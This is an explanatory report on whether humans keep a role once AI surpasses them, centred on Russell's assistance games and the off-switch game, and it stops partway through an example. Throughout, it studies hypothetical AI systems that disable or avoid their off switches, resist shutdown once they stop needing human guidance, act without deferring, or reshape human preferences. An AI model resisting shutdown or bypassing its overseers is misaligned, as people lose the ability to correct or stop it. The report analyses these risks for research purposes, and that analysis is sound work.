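# Whether humans keep a role once AI surpasses human cognition: Russell's control thesis and Bostrom's obsolescence thesis

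## The question and the two theses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do work that people do with their minds. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and machines have since come to beat the best people at more tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) names OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba among the companies working towards superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. If one of these companies succeeds, machines will outperform people at virtually every task that takes thought, and it is not obvious what role people would then have.

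One answer is that humans can stay in charge if they design the machines to serve human preferences. Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019). The other answer is that humans lose their place once machines do everything humans do better or more cheaply. Some readers find that view in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Defining "a place" first makes it easier to judge which answer is right.

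### A minister and her adviser

Suppose a finance minister has an AI adviser that is always right. In her first years she sometimes overruled it, and she was wrong each time. Now she signs whatever it recommends. Does she still have a job, any influence over decisions, or a salary?

The minister keeps her salary for as long as the law pays ministers. Little of her job remains, since the adviser writes the budget. It is harder to tell whether she still has a say. She could stop the budget tomorrow by refusing to sign it. But she has no good reason to refuse, everyone around her knows it, and a minister who blocked sound budgets on a whim would not keep her post for long. She has the formal right to decide, but it is unclear whether she can change what happens. A person can keep a nominal role after losing the effective power that once came with it.

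The minister's case mixes several positions that a human might keep or lose separately:

- Worker: the person who does the task. The minister and her staff used to write the budget, and the adviser has taken that over.
- Overseer: the person who checks the work and can send it back. This takes enough understanding to spot a mistake.
- Final decision-maker: the person with the last word, by law or custom, whether or not she understands the matter best.
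- Owner: the person with a legal claim on the machine or on what it earns. If the minister held shares in the adviser's manufacturer, she might do rather well out of losing her work.
- Beneficiary: anyone who gets the good of the result, as every citizen does who lives under a sound budget and had no part in making it.

The first four are institutional roles, meaning that rules or customs define them. The last is weaker. A well-kept pet is a beneficiary too.

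A claim about humans in general can hold for them in some roles but not others. People could be useless as workers and still own everything, since a landlord does not have to be better than his tenants at anything. Amadori and colleagues describe a family of expert views, which they call the replacement doctrine, that allows for this. In its most far-reaching versions, machines take over nearly all work, and humans stay in the economy only as owners of capital and as consumers. Someone who holds that view believes in both human obsolescence and human ownership, without contradiction.

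Both theses below are predictions about whether humans will keep a role. Whether they should keep one is a separate question, and answering it takes a judgement of value. Two people may both expect ministers to become figureheads, yet one may think this a disaster while the other welcomes it because she cares about good budgets and not about who writes them. Wanting humans to keep the last word is no evidence that they will, and predicting that they will lose it doesn't show that they should.

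### Where the two labels come from

The paired names "control thesis" and "obsolescence thesis" come from *The Many Kings Problem*, an essay by Yooin Song, an independent researcher in Seoul. Song self-published it on Zenodo as a working paper (version 1.0, 19 May 2026). Zenodo accepts research files without peer review, and no journal or referee has vetted the essay's account of the field.

Song starts from a deliberately extreme assumption that AI has overtaken people in every measurable domain, including scientific discovery, art, persuasion and enforcement. It has also caught up in areas that might have left people a niche, such as manual work and unwritten knowledge. Song asks what role humans would still have in that case, and says two answers dominate.

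Song, citing Russell's 2019 book, presents the control thesis as the claim that humans persist because they keep the institutional capacity to constrain, through design, what AI pursues. Song objects that controlling a system requires people to monitor it, evaluate its decisions and override the bad ones, and that they become less able to do this as the system surpasses them, which is when they most need to. The minister has this problem, since her checks become less useful as her adviser improves.

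The objection has a gap, though, because Song defines the thesis in terms of designing a machine but then attacks the supervision of a machine already at work. If designers could give a machine the right aims at the start, the later decline of human supervision might matter less. Song's objection does not settle the large question of whether they can.

The obsolescence thesis, for which Song cites Bostrom's 2014 book, is that humans will not persist, because no rational order would keep a slower and more error-prone component once it had a better one. Song's objection is conceptual: the argument works only if performance alone decides who fills an institutional role. A minister, for example, holds her post because somebody elected or appointed her, not because she is the best forecaster in the country. Whether such roles do follow ability needs to be tested separately.

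Song thinks both theses also go wrong by treating AI as a single agent that will one day pass a verdict on humanity. In Song's view, rival AI systems could never agree on a verdict.

In these definitions, Song uses "persist" both for staying alive and for keeping a role. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence, has described a future in which humans survive like animals in a zoo, alive but without any power over their lives. Those humans would persist only in the first sense. The question here is whether humans keep a role, so survival alone does not count as a yes.

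Russell and Bostrom also may not hold the views that Song assigns to them. When defining the theses, Song cites a whole book for each author, with no page number or quotation. Russell's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, fits the "control" label. But the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who reviewed Bostrom's book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, took its main concern to be the "control problem" too, meaning how to engineer superintelligent machines so that the outcome is safe and good for humanity. On that reading, the two men share a worry, and the opposition between them is partly Song's creation. The next sections compare Song's labels with the original books. Until then, this report uses "control thesis" and "obsolescence thesis" in Song's sense.

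Nobody else seems to use this pair of terms. A web search for the two phrases together finds only Song's essay, though one search can easily miss an article. Other writers divide the field differently. Besides the replacement doctrine, Amadori and colleagues distinguish a dominance doctrine, on which the first country or company to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others, and an extinction doctrine, on which humanity loses control and dies out or is permanently disempowered. Believers in dominance assume that the operators can control the machine, so they accept a version of the control thesis, though a grim one for most people, because only a handful of winners are in control. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical taxonomy, starts from a two-premise argument for doom (AI becomes extremely powerful; if it does, it destroys humanity) and sorts the ways in which humanity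 might survive. Unlike these, Song's division has the advantage of being about roles, but it leaves out the question of which humans keep them.

### Turing and Good

Both worries predate the books. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some point.

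In 1965 another mathematician, Irving John Good, expressed both worries in a short passage that Scientific American reprints. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

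The first half of that conclusion is that one kind of worker, the inventor, becomes obsolete. The proviso is about control, and it is strange because Good expects the machine to explain to people how to control it, rather than expecting them to work it out themselves. This helps only if the machine is already willing to explain.

### How often people argue each view

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) estimate roughly how common these arguments are, using the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technology executives and other public figures. In the September 2026 revision, they cover 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break down what each guest said about AI into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and the stated and unstated premises that lead to it. They then grouped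 the chains that rely on the same causal story, and counted chains and speakers. To check the extraction, two doctoral students read 200 of the chains, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

The categories belong to Truong and colleagues, who were not testing Song's theses. These are the nearest matches:

| Argument | Bearing on Song's theses | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | For obsolescence | 7 | 6 |
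| Machines surpass humans at work, and niches for human labour shrink | For obsolescence, as workers | 4 | 4 |
| Human oversight and safeguards can manage the risks | For control | 4 | 4 |
| People can keep control of AI, however intelligent it is | For control | 3 | 3 |
| Goals that serve human values prevent loss of control | For control | 1 | 1 |
| The gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable | Against control | 6 | 4 |

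The numbers are small and come from guests one host chose, so they can't be used to infer what experts in general believe. They do cast some doubt on Song's claim that two answers dominate. The argument closest to Song's wording of the control thesis, in which safety comes from the goals people give the machine, appears in only one chain. Far more speakers (12, in 14 chains) argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, which is neither of Song's theses. In that argument, people are eliminated because they obstruct the machine's goals, and being outperformed matters only because it leaves them unable to resist. On employment, 17 speakers in 18 chains argued that AI takes over routine tasks and people move up to more creative work or to directing the machines, which directly contradicts the claim that workers become obsolete.

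Truong and colleagues also looked at where opposing speakers first disagree, which bears on the difference between "will" and "should". In the debate on existential risk, 40.1% of root disagreements (those that would remain after the speakers had settled the others) are about what causes what, although causal claims make up only 28.6% of the premises. Forecasts account for 25.7% of the roots and 10.7% of the premises. Value judgements make up a smaller share of the roots (11.1%) than of the premises (16.6%).

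One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure. The estimated share of disputes about values may be too low, because people often leave their values unsaid in conversation and the language models had to infer the missing premises. Still, the result suggests that much of this disagreement is about forecasts and causal mechanisms, which evidence can help resolve.

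### How near the premise is

All of this depends on machines that surpass people at everything, and no single test measures that. A partial measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. Amadori and colleagues (2025) cited METR for a horizon that doubled every seven months, but that figure is already out of date. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gave roughly four months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR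 warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, however, and success half the time is far short of an adviser who is always right. The premise is no longer remote for self-contained software work, but it is still an assumption for the whole of Song's list, which includes coordination and enforcement.

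## How Russell's design would keep humans in charge

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines far more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to modern humans, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans choose to do. Russell thinks AI researchers may be about to put their own species in the same position.

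Russell thinks a ban on building such machines is unlikely to work. Much of the progress happens on whiteboards, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. Work on harmless tools such as travel planners also tends to produce general techniques. The financial incentive is enormous too. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) estimates that if general-purpose AI gave everyone on Earth a standard of living considered respectable in a developed country, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. Since he expects the research to continue, he asks what makes better AI dangerous.

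### Machines with fixed objectives

Russell argues that the field has been building the wrong kind of machine. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. A satnav minimises journey time, and a chess program looks for checkmate. This works when the objective is exactly right, as it is in chess. Outside games, people rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and the machine gives no weight to whatever they leave out. Russell compares people who set such incomplete objectives to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved.

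In one of Russell's examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that restores the water very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The machine did what it was asked, but nobody had specified that the air must stay breathable. Russell summarized the problem in lecture slides from 2020 as "the better the AI, the worse the outcome", because a more capable machine can find more drastic ways to achieve its objective.

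Russell argues that people can't rely on turning a machine off, because its objective gives it a reason to stop them. His usual example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch is a step towards fetching the coffee. No programmer has to give it an instinct for survival, and the same reasoning applies to a machine that is curing cancer or calculating digits of pi. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article adapted from the book, Russell argues that a superintelligent machine will already have foreseen any attempt to switch it off. He writes that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

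Russell expects a very capable machine to find a way around any rule that stands between it and its objective. When the logician Moshe Vardi proposed the objective "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch", Russell answered that the robot could leave the switch alone and surround it with a moat full of piranhas. People have failed for thousands of years to write tax law without loopholes, even though the tax avoiders were only human. The best solution to tax avoidance is a taxpayer who wants to pay, and Russell similarly wants a machine whose own objective leads it to accept the off switch.

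### The three principles

His alternative changes what the machine is for. It rests on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the evidence from which the machine learns about them.

"Preferences" here covers anything a person might care about, however trivial or grand. The machine would predict separately for each person which life they would prefer, and treat that prediction as incomplete. Russell does not propose to install a list of approved values, least of all his own. The machine would learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning without acquiring a desire for coffee.

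The principles only work together. A machine that served human preferences but was certain it knew them would repeat the Midas problem, since it would have no reason to ask anyone about them. Uncertainty changes what the machine does only if someone can supply the missing information. As Russell points out, a machine that can never learn more about its objective may as well average over all the possibilities and pursue that average as a fixed goal.

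### Assistance games

Russell formalizes his design as an assistance game between Harriet the human and Robbie the robot, who both try to get the best outcome for Harriet. Harriet knows her own preferences. Robbie has only a probability for each set of preferences she might have. (Saying that Robbie "believes" or "expects" something refers to these probabilities and implies nothing about whether Robbie is conscious.) Harriet's actions are clues to her preferences, and because she knows that Robbie is watching, she can choose them partly to teach it.

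In the book's simplest example, the players make paperclips and staples. Harriet's values for the two add up to $1, so if a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her, a staple is worth 55. Robbie doesn't know either value at first. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If Harriet had those values and were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, that would be a mistake, because Robbie would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each instead, she loses ten cents on her own move, but Robbie responds by making 50 of each, for a total of $51.

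Robbie gets that interpretation from solving the game, so nobody has to program it in. Solving the game means finding a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing only their own. In the solution, Harriet makes one of each if she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and otherwise makes two of whichever she prefers. Robbie never learns the exact value, but it learns enough to make the right things.

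### The off-switch game

The game that bears most directly on control contains a single proposal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, imagine a robot that is considering some action. Call the action's value to the human U. The human knows U, at least well enough to tell whether it is positive. The robot has only a range of possible values and a probability for each. It has three options:

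- Act at once and bypass the human. She gets U, whatever U turns out to be.
- Switch itself off. She gets 0.
- Propose the action and wait. She either allows it and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0.

If the robot decides alone, acting is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities, and switching itself off is worth 0. Its best choice is worth the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0).

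If the robot waits and the human decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so she gets the larger of U and 0. The value of waiting, averaged over the robot's probabilities, is therefore E[max(U, 0)].

That can never be the worse deal. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the average of U, and at least as large as 0:

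E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better than either alternative. Deciding alone would mean committing before it knows whether the action is good, whereas waiting leaves the decision to someone who already knows.

In Russell's worked example, Robbie is thinking of booking Harriet into an expensive hotel. Allowing for the price, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, and Robbie treats every value in that range as equally likely. The average is +10, so a Robbie that had to decide alone would book. If Robbie asks first, there is a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. There is a 60% chance that she agrees, in which case the value lies somewhere between 0 and 60 and averages 30:

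0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18

On page 198 of the book, waiting for Harriet's decision is worth 18 and acting without it is worth 10. The difference of 8 comes from Harriet blocking bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of occurring and an average value to her of −20. Russell also mentions the opposite case, where the booking's value ranges from −60 to +40. The average is then −10, so Robbie on its own would drop the plan. Asking Harriet is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because there is a 40% chance that she would like the hotel, and its average value to her would then be 20.

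The gain from waiting depends on Harriet knowing what she wants. If a coin flip decided whether the booking went ahead, waiting would be worth 5 and booking at once would be worth 10, so Robbie would do better to book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point using lightning as the example. A robot of this kind has a reason to leave its switch within reach of a person whose choice gives it information about U, but no reason to leave itself open to random shutdowns.

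### What the proof takes for granted

The proof about Harriet assumes that she never chooses wrongly. Russell acknowledges this and compares her to the perfectly rigid beams that engineers assume, but he adds that the assumption is probably much worse in her case, because humans are nowhere near rational. Human error weakens the robot's incentive to wait, and so does everything the robot learns about what she wants. The next section covers both effects.

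Other assumptions concern the robot, and the philosopher Sven Neth examines them in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The off-switch result resembles a 1967 theorem by Good, the mathematician who imagined the ultraintelligent machine, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain that they will revise their probabilities correctly when evidence comes in. Neth doubts that real machines will meet either condition. Designers might want a machine that pays special attention to the worst case, and such a machine can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Revising probabilities exactly also takes so much computation that a real machine could at best approximate it. A machine that allows for its own mistakes in revising will sometimes do better, by its own estimate, to turn down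 free information such as Harriet's answer.

Robbie also has to hear the answer correctly. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth anything from −10 to +90, which makes Robbie 90% sure that Harriet will like it. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Robbie mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, a little more than once in eighty times, the advantage of asking disappears. In Russell's original example, Robbie could mishear almost a third of her answers and still do better by asking.

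Neth has shown that deference is not guaranteed, but not that machines will resist. The two hotel examples suggest that a robot that is unsure and could do real damage has so much to gain by asking that small flaws in its reasoning won't stop it. The trouble would lie with a confident robot, which gains so little by asking that a small flaw could lead it to act without doing so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a further gap. In their game, the robot learns about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. It could gain from doing so only if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Russell counts the abundance of other sources as a reason for optimism, since machines can learn what people want from books, films and broadcasts, and from the fact that people put vases in the middle of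 the table. But learning from these sources would also reduce Robbie's need for guidance from Harriet.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer building a robot for customers with varying tastes, and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and that an underconfident one gets little done.

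### From hotel bookings to Minecraft

The example of Harriet's hotel involves one decision and one unknown number, but an assistant in the real world would face an immense range of possible goals. Russell wrote in 2022 that researchers would have to go through AI area by area, from search to planning to machine learning, and remove the assumption that the objective is known.

The best-known attempt to work at a larger scale is *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper by Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues. Their assistant helps a person build things in the video game Minecraft without knowing what the person wants to build, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with a neural network that predicts the person's next actions and the reward. The method outperformed both imitation of human play and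 reinforcement learning without planning. In a trial with human players, the assistant significantly reduced how many actions they needed to finish a building.

So an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a setting too large for anyone to solve by hand. But the trial measured how well the assistant helped with building, and the assistant was not superhuman at finding ways to avoid an off switch. The trial is evidence that the approach is practical, but it provides little evidence about whether the approach is safe.

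Most AI systems in use are not solutions to assistance games. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. In 2022 Russell thought the field would probably move back within a decade from pure deep learning towards modular systems based on logic and probability, but there is little sign of this yet. Uncertainty about the objective would have an obvious place in such systems.

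### Which roles the design secures

Suppose that all of this worked. Which of the finance minister's positions would humans still hold?

Humans would be principals, the parties whose preferences the machine serves. They would hold that role because the designer writes their preferences into the machine's objective, whatever their abilities. A toddler would qualify as fully as a Nobel laureate, and a more capable machine would only serve both better. If Russell's design is feasible, at least one human role does not depend on human performance, which is a real reply to the obsolescence thesis.

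Humans are less secure as overseers. Harriet gets to approve the hotel because she knows how much she would enjoy it and Robbie does not. Her rank alone would not make Robbie defer to her. She might also know facts about the world that Robbie lacks, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that such facts would justify an off switch even if the robot knew her preferences exactly. But she would know few facts that a superintelligence did not. The minister's adviser is always right and only proposes budgets with a positive U, so it gains nothing by waiting for her signature.

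While the deference lasts, humans also have effective power as final decision-makers, since Harriet's refusal stops the booking. But that power depends on the machine's calculation that her answer is worth having. The mathematics doesn't include employment or ownership, so Harriet would be Robbie's principal whether or not she had a job, and whether she had bought Robbie or borrowed it.

A principal whom nobody needs to consult is little more than a beneficiary. A baby whose fortune is managed by trustees, for example, is not in charge of them, even though they act entirely in its interests.

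The human role could also become hollow if machines satisfied people by changing what they want into something easier to supply. Russell argues that social media algorithms already change people in this way, because people with more extreme views click more predictably. Neth adds that an off switch does not solve the problem. If Robbie had changed Harriet's tastes, she would happily approve the hotel and see no reason to switch Robbie off.

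Keeping humans in charge also requires deciding which humans' preferences count. Russell considers a "loyal" AI that attends only to its owner's preferences, but rejects it because an owner who cares nothing for other people could have a machine that harms them. In his review of the book, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to barring everyone from having such a machine. The disagreement affects which humans keep a role, because loyal machines would not act on behalf of people who own none. If machines serve everyone instead, somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, which Russell lists among the unsolved problems.

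### How well Song's label fits

Song's control thesis predicts that humans will persist through institutional capacity and design. The word "design" fits Russell well. The rest fits badly.

Russell claims only that humans can stay in charge if researchers rebuild AI on different foundations. If they carry on as they are, he considers it almost inevitable that machines will take control, as Turing expected. He hopes for machines that are "provably beneficial", but calls that phrase "an aspiration rather than a promise". In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Russell gave a ban on general-purpose AI little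 chance in 2019, but he now supports this prohibition, so he can hardly believe that humans already have the means of control.

Song's label also puts the safeguard in the wrong place. In Russell's plan, the machine leaves the off switch alone because it calculates that doing so serves its own objective, so nobody has to outwit it. Song's objection that human supervision will fail would be strong against a plan that relied on people watching the machine. If Russell's assumptions hold, better reasoning makes the machine more reliable, which is why the slides that open with a warning about better AI later include the claim "the better the AI, the better the outcome". Part of Song's objection still applies, since Harriet has to recognise a bad proposal.

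Institutions are needed earlier, to make builders use the design. Russell thinks the market will help, because one badly designed product could ruin a whole industry. His example is a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for hungry children because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Yet he also describes how the race to sell self-driving cars has rewarded companies for haste over careful engineering. Russell is openly pessimistic about enforcement. A single villain could remove the safeguards and deploy a badly designed machine, and the world's record against malicious software gives Russell little hope of preventing this. So he does need human institutions that can impose constraints, chiefly on other humans.

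### Work and enfeeblement

Even if the design succeeded completely, most people would lose the work they do now. Russell expects general-purpose AI to remove the need for the "armies of specialists" who carry out large projects. In principle, everyone could have a private organisation of software agents and robots able to build bridges, run elections or teach children to read.

According to Russell, the jobs that remain are those in which people want to deal with another person, such as carer, counsellor, coach and companion. He thinks this work will need a much better scientific basis than it has today if it is to be valuable and well paid. A machine's superior performance might not matter in these jobs, because being human is part of the service. It is unclear how many jobs this would cover. Teaching seems a good candidate, but Russell also lists teaching children to read among the things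 machines could do. He said in 2022 that human attention would become relatively more expensive, which at least suggests that people who offer it could find buyers.

Russell's deeper worry is that humans will forget how to run things. Until now, civilisation has survived only because each generation learned how to run it from the one before, which he estimates has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning in total. Once machines can manage everything, people lose the practical reason to go on learning, and if the teaching stops, nobody can easily restart it. Russell calls this enfeeblement and describes its victims as lotus eaters. He refers to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a machine for everything and have lost the ability to repair it.

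Well-designed machines might recognize that too much help would erode people's skills, and hold back so that people had to exert themselves. Russell doubts that people would put up with this for long. Exertion is tiring, and designers could always make the next machine slightly too helpful. People could become dependent this way without any machine disobeying them. Each small step would give them what they asked for, and because the loss of skill would take generations, people might never reach a moment when refusing more help seemed worth the trouble. The humans at the end of this process would still be principals with a working off switch, but they could not use it because they could not survive without the machines.

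## Whether human control survives a widening gap in ability

In Russell's design, the machine leaves its off switch alone because a human's answer is worth waiting for. The answer's value depends on how often the human is right and how much the machine still has to learn from her, and both can change as the machine improves. Song objected that human supervision fails just when people most need it. This could happen in several ways, and a defence against one may not work against another.

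### Human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should not always defer to humans. They think a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not offer the child a way to turn it off, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad. An adult who supervises a superintelligence may be in much the same position as the toddler.

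Russell's hotel example shows how an adult could get there. (The arithmetic here is this report's own.) Suppose Harriet answers wrongly with probability e, so that she sometimes blocks a good booking or allows a bad one. Asking her is then worth

(1 − e) × E[max(U, 0)] + e × E[min(U, 0)]

The first average is what she gets if she always chooses correctly, and the second if she always chooses wrongly. When the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, these averages are 18 and −8, so asking is worth 18 − 26e. Booking at once is worth 10, so asking is better for Robbie only if Harriet errs less than about 31% of the time.

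Now suppose Robbie learns more about Harriet's tastes and narrows the range to between −5 and 25. The average is still 10, but Harriet has much less to correct, and the limit falls to about 4%.

| Robbie's range for the booking's value | Value of booking at once | Value of asking a Harriet who never errs | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18.00 | 31% |
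| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.42 | 4% |
| −1 to 21 | 10 | 10.02 | 0.2% |

If Harriet errs one time in ten, she keeps the decision in the first row and loses it in the second, although she judges hotels equally well in both. Robbie serves her preferences in every row, so she is still the principal. But she makes the final decision only while her judgement is better than Robbie's best guess, so that role does depend on operational superiority.

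Harriet can be better off when Robbie decides without her. In the second row, if she errs 10% of the time, asking her is worth 9.33, so she gains 0.67 on average when Robbie books without asking. This assumes that Robbie's range is right. If the true range is still −40 to 60 and Robbie has become too confident, asking her would have been worth 15.4, so she loses 5.4 on average when Robbie doesn't ask.

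People probably don't err at a constant rate, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who goes wrong mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting is then

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′ measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The second term remains as long as she sometimes overrules a good guess. So a robot that keeps learning will eventually stop deferring to a human who makes any mistakes, unless the action is worth nothing either way. Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error,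 and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

### When the machine has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the trouble starts before the machine has learned everything. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, he describes a machine that is unsure which of several goals is right. If it starts to pursue one and its programmers try to shut it down, their reaction is evidence that it picked the wrong goal. If the machine must then choose between guessing again and letting people take over, it may well do better to shut down, because the people know which goal is right.

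Yudkowsky adds that the machine could instead stay on, learn from people until they have nothing more to teach it, and then pursue the goal on its own. A machine much better than people at achieving goals will prefer this to shutting down. If it foresees that it will one day stop needing their guidance, it already has a reason not to let them switch it off.

Designers can't preserve human control by making the goal impossible to learn, because the machine would then learn nothing from human behaviour and have no reason to consult anyone. The connection between Harriet's behaviour and the goal makes her answers informative, but it also lets Robbie learn everything she knows about the goal.

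The danger is greatest if the machine becomes certain of the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Colour is the only human preference that matters to this goal, so the machine has a reason to ask people about it, but once they say red, it no longer needs them.

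Ryan Carey reached a similar conclusion in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) He constructed cases in which a machine loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because programmers made a mistake in the set of possible human preferences it considers. Carey suggested looking for machines whose obedience depends on much less, such as one small module that people have verified, so that they would still obey if there were errors elsewhere.

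Neth argues that this weakens the case for Russell's off switch, which was meant to spare designers from having to get the machine's goal right the first time. If deference depends on the machine's initial probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which may be as hard. Neth also points out that a machine can listen to a person without deferring to her. In his version of the hotel example, Robbie loses nothing by hearing Harriet out, but if her answers are misleading 2% of the time, it will book the hotel no matter what she says. That matters little for a hotel, but Neth is concerned with irreversible actions, where a single failure to defer could do permanent harm.

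In an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell responded to the criticism that designers who can't write down human preferences will be no better at writing the rule for learning them. He replied that someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is probably far simpler than the preferences themselves, but he objected that if the rule leads the machine to the wrong goal, the machine will be no easier to switch off just because it learned that goal from humans. Russell maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, because it would start with weak assumptions and only gradually converge.

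*Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Russell differently. It argues that if the machine reasons well and the true human preferences are among those it considers, it will refuse to shut down only when shutting down would be worse for humans. The post sees the real problems as the risk that designers leave out the true preferences, and competition that rewards machines for effective action more than for accurate beliefs.

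In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reports a conversation with Russell. As Christiano understood him, Russell thinks that inferring human preferences perfectly may be too hard, but that cognitive science might "keep up" with AI, so that the best available account of human preferences is always good enough for the AI systems of the time. Christiano finds this plausible mainly for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

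The defence may show that people would be safe, but it does not show that they would still make the final decisions. Both sides accept that a machine with nothing left to learn has no need to defer to people, but they disagree about whether it will have learned the right thing.

Other designs may not avoid the difficulty. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about competent agents with an off switch. They suggest that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to stop people from pressing the switch or get them to press it, even when the agents must sacrifice something to do so. A designer who wants a useful machine that is indifferent to its switch will have to give up one of those conditions.

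### Speed and understanding

This section has so far assumed that the human has as much time as she needs. *Control Inversion* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, compares people in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive who lives far more slowly than her company. If the company ran fifty times faster than she did (an illustrative figure), it would get through fifty working days during each of hers. After a weekend away, she would return to a company that had changed greatly. Even entirely loyal staff could be unable to use most of her instructions, because the situation would have changed before she finished giving them.

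She would also struggle to understand what they were doing. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, studied what happens when the machine knows things that the human doesn't. In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only her assistant knows which of the two a piece of code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

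| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

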